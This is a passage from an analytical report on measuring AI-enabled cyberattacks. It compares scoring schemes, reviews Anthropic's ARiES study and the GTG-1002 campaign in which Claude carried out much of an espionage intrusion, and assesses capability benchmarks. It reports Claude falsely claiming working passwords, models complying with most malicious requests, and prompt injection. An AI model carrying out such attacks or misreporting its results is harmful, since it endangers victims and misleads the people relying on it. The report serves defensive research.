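The test also depends on vendors choosing to take part. By Techzine's count, participation fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew that year. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and products, and SentinelOne (2025) gave a similar reason. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggests that economic conditions and market changes also contributed.

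These explanations are plausible, since the evaluations take a lot of work. But a vendor could give the same explanations if it expected a poor result, or if it had already advertised a perfect score and could only do worse. If the weakest products dropped out, the average detection rate would rise even though no product had improved. AI companies that volunteered figures on misuse of their models could likewise stop when the figures became embarrassing.

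### Britain's incident categories

Some scales rank incidents by their effects, not by the attacker's methods. Britain's NCSC has used six categories since 2018. A Category 1 attack, a national cyber emergency, disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 6 includes attacks on individuals. A theft that seriously affected a small accounting firm would be in Category 5, while the same theft from a large company would be in Category 3.

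This makes sense for an agency that has to decide which victims need national help. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC handled 204 incidents in its three most serious categories, up from 89 the year before. The rise does not show whether attackers had become more skilled, chosen larger victims or started using AI. Raters also have to decide what counts as a "serious" impact, and some categories include incidents that pose a considerable risk even if they have done little harm so far.

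A scale based on the size of the victim could also miss a likely effect of AI. If an AI agent broke into 1,000 small firms, each case might be rated Category 5 on its own, and the number of nationally significant incidents wouldn't change. The campaign would stand out only if someone recognised the cases as connected and rated them together.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it standardises | Would two people get the same result? | Can outsiders check it? | Who might distort it? | Upkeep |
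|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Inputs and formula | Often not | Only against the guidance | Software makers, or people who want credit for finding a flaw | New versions change the scores |
| EPSS | One event within 30 days | Yes, a model calculates it | Yes, against later attacks | Nobody obvious | Daily estimates and occasional new models |
| VERIS | Vocabulary | Not always; some choices need judgement | Only where records are public | Contributors that sell security | New categories can create false trends |
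| DARPA data | Traffic and attacks | Yes, with the same files and scoring rule | Yes, and critics did | Researchers who tune software to the data | None, so the data aged |
| ATT&CK Evaluations | Attack steps | MITRE alone judges | Partly; MITRE publishes the results | Vendors, by selective quotation or withdrawal | New attacks in each round |
| UK categories | Descriptions of harm | Depends on what they call "serious" | Rarely; many details are confidential | Agencies or victims that want more attention | The wording can last, but says nothing about methods |

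EPSS does best on most of these points because it makes a narrow prediction about something that sensors can record. CVSS measures severity, a much vaguer idea, which leads to disagreement over its scores. A score for how dangerous or sophisticated AI had made an attack would be closer to CVSS. A count of attacks in which investigators found specified traces of AI would be closer to EPSS and easier to check, but it would miss every attack that left no such traces.

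A measure can be useful even when people disagree about its scores. Most of Wunder and colleagues' participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but most also found it useful, partly because customers and colleagues recognise the scores. An imperfect metric for AI-enabled attacks could similarly help people to communicate. However, readers may mistake a judgement for a measurement when it is given as a decimal score, especially if they never see the inputs.

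Maintaining a standard metric may be the hardest problem, because AI changes faster than committees revise definitions. The DARPA data stayed the same, so results from different years were comparable but became less informative about current attacks. CVSS has changed, so a score of 7.8 may not mean the same thing in different versions. Verizon avoided both problems in its treatment of network devices. It had kept the underlying records, so it could apply the new definition to the old breaches and compare 1.5% with 5%, which would have been impossible with the published 0.3% alone.

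## What did Anthropic and Verizon find when they scored attackers?

Anthropic devised a risk score for attackers who use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to a year of cases in which people misused the company's Claude models. Verizon analysed most of the same cases for its yearly breach study. Anthropic stressed that attackers were becoming more dangerous, while Verizon stressed that most used AI for methods defenders already knew.

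### 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found them. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the user's techniques. The researchers summarised each user's activity, picked out the methods in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in that version of the catalogue.

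That is an average of 16.7 observations per account. The median account used 16 techniques, which is close to that average, so an observation appears to be one technique in one account, however many times the user asked for it. An observation also doesn't show whether Claude wrote code for the technique or carried it out. The data include both kinds of use, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

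Most of the activity was preparation. Claude helped 560 users (67%) write malware and 65% disguise files or code. It helped only 54 (6.5%) with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on AI less once they are inside a network and have to react to what they find there.

The selection probably makes typical attackers seem more active than they are. Someone who asked Claude for a single phishing email would leave little to match to ATT&CK, so the study may omit many such people. Guru and colleagues also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, although one person can have several accounts.

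### How ARiES works

The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components.

| Component | Points | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clearly the user means harm, how skilled the user seems, other intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and which interface the user chose |
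| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators |

Users get more points for "vulnerability" if they use the programming tool Claude Code or a connection that lets their own programs send requests, because both can automate an attack. The term doesn't refer to a software flaw here. Claude itself grades the user's skill based on their requests and choice of tools.

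Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they give two scenarios in which multiplying would hide an important case. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working attack program that can spread by itself, which is dangerous even though the user meant no harm. In the second, someone who clearly means harm uses Claude to make working malware, but there is no sign yet that anyone has used it against a victim.

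The points in this table are invented, but they show the effect.

| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental attack program | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware with no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Modest attack on a known victim | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 8,000 |

Adding keeps the first two cases visible, but it also gives the same 60 points to malware that has harmed nobody and to an attack with a real victim. A reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart. Guru and colleagues accept that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed and say they measure how concerning a case is. No later event could prove such a score wrong, so ARiES is more like CVSS than EPSS.

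About 80% of the users in the study had misused Claude Code. Those who used only the chat window had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those who used only the coding tools, even though the score gives extra points for coding tools. Either the interface adds very little to the score, or the chat users made up the difference in other parts of it.

### Why did the scores rise?

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues write that this suggests AI is helping attackers to conduct "increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease".

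They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic may have started to catch more serious attackers it would previously have missed. Its classifiers also supply part of the impact score, so an improved classifier might give the same behaviour more points.

More capable models could also have raised the scores. The vulnerability component reflects how much the model could contribute to the harm, so the same request might score higher if a newer version of Claude could do more with it. The danger would then have grown because the model had improved, even if attackers were behaving as before.

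The techniques changed little. The median was 16 in both halves of the year, and the concentration on early stages of an attack stayed stable. Attackers shifted modestly towards activity inside networks. Account discovery, in which an intruder finds out which user accounts exist, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues write that the growth in risk is concentrated among users who had Claude's help with the most harmful activities, such as lateral movement. Lateral movement can explain only part of that growth. If the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts, the second half had about 94 more accounts at medium risk or higher. Only 54 accounts involved lateral movement in the whole year, so they could explain little more than half of the increase even if all of them were in the second half. Other activities inside networks, such as stealing stored passwords,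 may explain some of the rest.

Counting accounts above a threshold can also make a small change look large. The average score over the year was 46.8. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by only about six points would lift the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

The study also reports that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The percentages can't establish this, because the share of risky accounts could rise while the total number fell.

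No outside group appears to have repeated the scoring, and repeating it would require access to Anthropic's logs. The company chose the accounts, wrote the summaries, set the weights and assigned the points. Hardy's team at the Citizen Lab had five people rate emails independently and checked how well the ratings agreed, but Guru and colleagues don't report a similar check on Claude's grades for skill.

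### Skill and number of techniques

Security analysts have traditionally judged attackers partly by their skill and by how many techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that neither is a good guide to the ARiES score. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. They removed skill from the total to avoid comparing it partly with itself. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is less than 8% in both cases.

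Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Using more techniques is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Lateral movement was a better indicator of risk, since the 54 users who had Claude's help with it averaged 56.4 points, nearly ten more than the average for all accounts.

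The correlations may be lower than they would be among attackers in general, because Anthropic's sample leaves out people whose activity was too slight to analyse. Many of them may have been unskilled and posed little risk, so excluding them would narrow the range of both skill and risk in the sample. Similarly, if a university admits only students with excellent entrance marks, those marks will predict final exam results poorly because they are all so similar.

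Mistakes in grading skill would also weaken the correlation. Claude may underrate an expert who writes simple requests to hand off routine work, or overrate a beginner who pastes in an expert's code. If such mistakes were common, skill would appear to matter less than it does. The study therefore shows that Claude's estimate of skill is a poor predictor of the rest of Anthropic's score, but it is weaker evidence that skill itself no longer matters.

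### Verizon's reading of the same cases

Verizon's analysis covers 793 accounts because its data ended in February 2026, a month earlier. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* lists Guru and Klein among its research partners, so the report is not an independent check on Anthropic's work.

Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these accounts, or at most seven, as high or critical risk. Nearly all the accounts at "medium risk or higher" were therefore medium risk. The increase from 33% to 56% was mainly a shift from the lowest of four categories to the one above it.

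Verizon also examined whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many of these programs used each technique in Anthropic's data, assuming that a technique few programs use is rare in practice. Across 9,897 observations, the median observation involved a technique used by 55 known programs. Fewer than 2.5% involved a rare technique, defined as one used by at most one known program.

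The measure can't detect a new technique. Anthropic had matched all the activity to existing ATT&CK entries, so "rare" can only mean uncommon among methods that MITRE already lists, as Verizon acknowledges. The number of programs is also an imperfect guide to how often attackers use a technique, since one popular tool may be used in more attacks than fifty obscure ones. And because the measure treats each technique separately, a new combination of common techniques looks ordinary.

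Verizon also compared the data with its own breach records. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws for 32%. Yet the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in several years, so Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This is weak evidence, because the share would also stay the same if phishing breaches were increasing at the same rate as other breaches.

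Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Defenders therefore need to keep up with faster attacks rather than reinvent their defences.

Both companies' conclusions can be true. Anthropic compared two halves of a year and looked closely at its most dangerous cases, so its report is mostly about change. Verizon looked at the period as a whole and asked what the typical case means for defenders. A company deciding what to monitor this month has good reason to follow Verizon, since known techniques make up nearly everything in the data. Anthropic's emphasis matters more for planning ahead, if the rise in risk is real. Verizon's team warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

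### GTG-1002 and what a list of techniques leaves out

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group later received an ARiES score of 100, the maximum.

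The range of techniques GTG-1002 used doesn't explain its score. The group used 30, compared with the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Its tools were also ordinary, mostly freely available programs that security testers use.

The unusual part of the attack was the scaffolding, the software that the group built around Claude. It connected Claude to the hacking tools, divided the attack into small tasks and passed the results of each stage to the next. Claude could search a victim's network, choose what to examine next and use the passwords it found, without a person giving each command. A list of the techniques used could be the same for someone who asked a chatbot 30 separate questions about hacking as for a group whose agent carried out a continuous attack.

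ARiES doesn't measure this difference directly either. None of its components rates how much the AI does without a human decision, and most of the other accounts had also used Claude Code. A total score of 100 also requires full marks for threat, which includes technical skill. Guru and colleagues write that the dividing line between low and high risk is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", but GTG-1002 doesn't illustrate this well because the group seems to have had both. Anthropic's original report described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

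### Was the campaign 80 to 90% autonomous?

Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical work" independently. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, several per second. That rate is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. But Anthropic's report doesn't explain how it turned these observations into a percentage, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

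Claude's share of the work in an attack depends on what counts as work. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude did 86% to 99% of the work in each example.

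Counting only the critical human decisions would instead put the AI's share at zero. People chose the targets and approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. AI News reports four to six critical human decisions per campaign.

Some steps are also hard to classify. Anthropic's 2025 report lists downloading the results among Claude's autonomous actions in the database example, but Guru and colleagues say a person directed the final download of stolen data. The two accounts may concern different victims or different stages, but anyone calculating a percentage would have to decide how to count the download.

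Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. A measure based on the number of requests would count these mistakes as work done by the AI, even though they created more work for people.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. The magazine pointed to Claude's fabrications and noted that AI companies might benefit if AI also did most of the defence work. But Anthropic also had to admit that its own product had broken into government agencies, which may not be good advertising. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that Claude did most of the routine work, but not a figure as precise as 80 to 90%.

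### What has MITRE changed in ATT&CK?

All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched an existing ATT&CK entry. But Guru and colleagues found no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing techniques, and Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE.

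MITRE's own record of the GTG-1002 campaign mentions Claude Code in almost every description, but usually beside the number of an ordinary technique, such as Account Discovery. The exceptions include Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, for the group's access to Claude Code, and Generate Content, for the notes Claude wrote about the attack. Software that counted only the technique numbers would therefore lose most of the information about AI.

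MITRE's record of the same campaign has 26 entries, four fewer than Anthropic counted, although both used the same vocabulary. It leaves out three techniques that Guru and colleagues name as signs of activity inside a victim's network, including the exploitation of remote services. MITRE relied on published accounts, while Anthropic had its own records of what the group did. Different versions of the catalogue may explain part of the gap.

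ATT&CK has changed twice since the version Anthropic used. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes version 19, which split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in Anthropic's data and appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Anyone comparing that figure with newer data will have to re-sort the old observations into the two new tactics. According to the website Hermes Codex, version 19 also added an entry called Query Public AI Services for attackers who use public AI models to research their targets.

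Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month announces more techniques involving AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. In these attacks, an attacker gives an AI model instructions that make it misbehave, either directly or by hiding them in material the model reads. These entries cover attacks on AI systems more than attacks by them. MITRE's summary doesn't mention an entry for an agent that runs an attack, so the gap Anthropic described probably remains, at least in part.

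One new entry might not close this gap. ATT&CK is a catalogue of methods, and autonomy describes how an attacker carries out any of them. An entry called "agentic orchestration" could record that an AI agent had linked several stages, but not which stages they were or how many decisions people had made. Victims might also be unable to tell when the entry applied. MITRE warns in its entry on obtaining AI that much of the activity happens where the target can't see it.

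AI companies see more, but they can still miss part of an attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker in the Mexican case used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the intrusion. The targets included a municipal water utility. A score based on Anthropic's logs alone would have covered only part of the operation.

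## Can tests of AI models stand in for counts of attacks?

Even AI companies' logs leave doubt about how much of an attack the AI carried out. A capability test removes that doubt, because researchers choose the model, give it a hacking task and record everything it does. They can also test a model before any criminal has access to it. However, a high score does not by itself establish that attacks of the same kind are happening or soon will be.

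### Questions, puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest tests are sets of questions, scored by the share the model answers correctly. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that correctly answers questions about how an attack works may still be unable to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weakened program or website. The usual score is the share of puzzles solved. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a test that combined public question sets with forty public puzzles. Amazon counted only what the model solved in a single response, without a second try.

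A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a longer attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which takes a human specialist about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The same ten attempts give a score of 30% or 69%, depending on whether partial progress counts. Counting steps shows improvement before a model can finish the range, but it gives easy and hard steps equal weight.

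Some researchers express a model's test results as a length of task, often called a time horizon. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a specialist four hours, its time horizon is four hours, however long the model itself needs. This puts results from different tests on one scale, but it requires good measurements of how long people take.

Researchers can also report cost. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's figures for a range test of fixed length: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, while an attacker cares about the price of a success:

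average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If the $1.19 attempt succeeded one time in 100, each success would cost $119 on average, more than an $85 attempt that always worked.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no help in reaching it.

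| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The figures appear in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refer to a single run, which cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

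Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one of Windows' own protections was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way.

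Other conditions could have made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems, both of which give attackers extra ways in. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve Zero Energy. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would manage twelve in a row about once in twenty tries. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they can't show what share of real companies the model could break into. Estimating that would require testing the model on many networks that resemble those of real companies, with active defenders.

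AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. That rating is based on what the models can do and does not measure how they are used.

### Attempts at a common framework

Google DeepMind tried to link its tests to real attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They selected seven types of attack, including phishing and denial of service (overloading a website until it fails), and looked for "bottlenecks", the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They then chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those stages.

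How much an AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on which part of the work it makes cheaper. If an attack costs $10,000, with $8,000 spent on finding a flaw and $2,000 on everything else, halving the cost of finding the flaw makes the attack 40% cheaper, while halving the other costs saves only 10%. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks instead of groceries.

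However, their published test results are success rates, not measured costs. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but in only about 6% of attempts to exploit flaws. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, April 2025) concluded that current models were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities by themselves. The Zero Energy result shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated.

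The seven types wouldn't work as categories for counting attacks, because they overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues list a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot as an example of phishing, although malware is another of the seven.

MITRE's OCCULT, presented in February 2025, is a method for designing tests (Kouremetis et al., *OCCULT*). Its scenarios range from an AI that helps a person prepare an attack to one that carries it out alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, OCCULT relates what models do to catalogues such as ATT&CK. This could be useful for a common metric, because test results and incident reports would then use the same names for techniques.

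In an early test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions about offensive hacking, according to an abstract circulated at Auburn University. SC Media quotes the researchers as saying that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". They therefore also tested models as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of real networks.

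The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published guidance on testing the cyber abilities of AI models. Each member tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed a danger threshold. Most of the thresholds concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out whole attacks without human involvement.

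The companies agree less on how to recognise these abilities. Their thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for attackers, and the Forum acknowledges that such words leave room for judgement. The guidance lists nine benchmarks that members cite, but names more than one company for only two of them. One of the two, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix software rather than attack it.

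The most ambitious attempt at a single number comes from Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a Cyber Weapon Index:

index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain score) ÷ 2

The vulnerability research score depends on how well a model finds flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code. The kill chain score depends on how many of seven stages it completes in an attack on a test network, both with and without a login to start from. Booz Allen checks progress against the network's records instead of relying on the model's reports. This is sensible because Claude falsely reported having working passwords during the GTG-1002 spying campaign.

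Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, the average of component scores of 74 and 86, and Grok-4.5 was second with 49. Models with the same average can have very different component scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both have 38 points, but Kimi K3 scored 38 on each component, while Muse Spark scored 20 for finding flaws and 56 for moving through a network. Of the two, Kimi K3 would be the greater worry for a software maker, and Muse Spark for a company guarding its office network.

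Outsiders would struggle to recalculate the index because Booz Allen's description of its method doesn't give the number of points for each stage. The description also reports that models of every type scored near the maximum at finding a planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have a vulnerability research score of zero. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing how much the planted flaw counted. The security writer Adrian Sanabria liked the test's simplicity, because real attacks are simpler than most hacking puzzles. But in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he was puzzled that a chart showed five models reaching the final objective when the text credited only two with doing so. He inferred that full marks require a model to reach it reliably.

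| Framework | What it scores | Who scores | Could others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's | Share of 50 challenges solved | Google DeepMind, on its own model | Only with access to the private challenges |
| OCCULT | Knowledge, and performance in simulated attacks | MITRE | The method, yes; the simulations only with CyberLayer |
| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | Nothing itself; it describes tests and thresholds | Each company, on its own models | Depends on the test and the tools |
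| Cyber Weapon Index | Flaws found and stages reached | Booz Allen | Not from the published method alone |

Google DeepMind's challenges are private. The company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, withholds the ones it supplied because a model may have seen a public solution in training and can pass by remembering it. Keeping the challenges private reduces this risk but makes the tests harder for outsiders to repeat.

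### How long does a score stay useful?

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Zero Energy was close to saturation the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". On the Cyber Weapon Index, only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack reliably at first, but GPT-6 Astra did so too less than a week later.

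Irregular warns in *CyScenarioBench* that existing tests offer "diminishing insight into real-world risk". Irregular has an interest in promoting its own newer tests, but the results support the warning. Its new test may soon become less informative too. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

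Replacing a saturated test with a harder one makes results from different years hard to compare, as with MITRE's product tests. "Harder" is also difficult to define, because a task that seems difficult to a person isn't necessarily difficult for a model. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test with real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, although neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Chance may explain some of these differences.

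Cost and time can still reveal differences between models when success rates reach 100%. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer model's median cost was about 40% of the older one's.

Scores also depend on the software used with the model. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found that general-purpose models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers when they had a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's plans into exact commands. Booz Allen tested 18 models without such software so that it could compare the models themselves, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth, with 13 points. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Claude Mythos when Booz Allen paired it with supporting software built for attacks.

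The ranking still shows how the models compare without help, so "erased" is a little strong. But attackers can give a model help, as GTG-1002 did when it built its own software around Claude. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would to get the best performance from it.

### Capability and frequency

Even a perfect test would not measure how often attacks happen. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue this in detail in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Risk assessment normally has three parts: identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it will, and estimating how bad the consequences would be. A capability test identifies what could go wrong and helps estimate how often it will, since attackers are unlikely to rely on a model that usually fails. But their decision to use a model also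 depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences.

A simple calculation shows how much a test leaves out:

successful attacks = attackers using the model × attempts per attacker × success rate

A test can estimate only a model's success rate, and only for targets like those in the test. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Ten attackers who each make ten attempts with a model that always succeeds will carry out 100 successful attacks, while 1,000 attackers who each make ten attempts with a model that succeeds one time in ten will carry out 1,000.

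Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their approach on a common form of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 realistic requests and sent them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% of them correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because the answers mostly saved time for people who already had some skill. The rating was their own judgement, so it can't replace a count of attacks either.

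They also pointed to phishing. Studies had shown that models could write convincing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count of phishing dropped suddenly when a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that attackers were short of web addresses rather than well-written emails, so a test of email writing did not measure what was limiting phishing.

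The study of emails detected by Barracuda found that AI was writing about half of spam by April 2025, which casts doubt on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's inference that few attackers were using AI for phishing. Criminals can switch to AI without sending any more emails, so AI's share can rise while the total stays flat. Test scores and total attack counts don't measure that share.

### Do tests warn of attacks?

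Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a good reply to their argument, which is that researchers should test many abilities and treat the results as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will adopt. They accept that their own method probably misses important factors, but answer that defenders can't prepare for everything and have to set priorities. Booz Allen makes a similar early-warning argument for its index, which it describes as a way to prepare defences before a capability appears in real attacks.

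Open-weight models are the clearest example of how such a warning could work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with leading closed models and found them 4 to 7 months behind, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match it between about January and April 2027, and anyone could then run that model without an AI company's safeguards. This makes AISI's decision to test with safeguards off more relevant to real attacks. But the estimate only covers when attackers could have the capability, not when they will use it.

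Tests don't always give a warning in time. Claude was already doing most of GTG-1002's routine work in September 2025, but no model completed the test The Last Ones alone until the following April. The spies made the important decisions themselves, so they didn't need an AI that could carry out a whole attack alone.

By November 2026, AI capability seemed to have grown faster than observed attacks in Britain. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. The project that maintains Linux's core software had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. But experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne expected such a rise, and warned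 of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented number of incidents in the coming months.

Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attacks had therefore begun to increase before the review came out, and at least part of the apparent gap was a delay in recognising or reporting them. The NCSC's announcement made the review's statement out of date, so the review can't be used as proof that AI's new abilities weren't reaching attackers.

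The gap may not have closed completely, however. Horne described a surge in newly discovered flaws, while the NCSC's later announcement was about attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster. Sanabria wrote in September that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. He explained that flaws several years old still work well enough. More discoveries can even reduce attacks if software makers find the flaws first and their customers install the fixes.

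The NCSC responded to Zero Energy without waiting for a matching rise in attacks. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is reasonable, because improving a large organisation's defences can take longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI's comparison suggests. But defenders also need to know how often such warnings are right and how far ahead of attacks they come. To find out, researchers would have to compare the dates of test results with the dates of real attacks that used the same capabilities, so they would still need the attack counts that the tests were meant to replace.

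## How much difference does the AI make?

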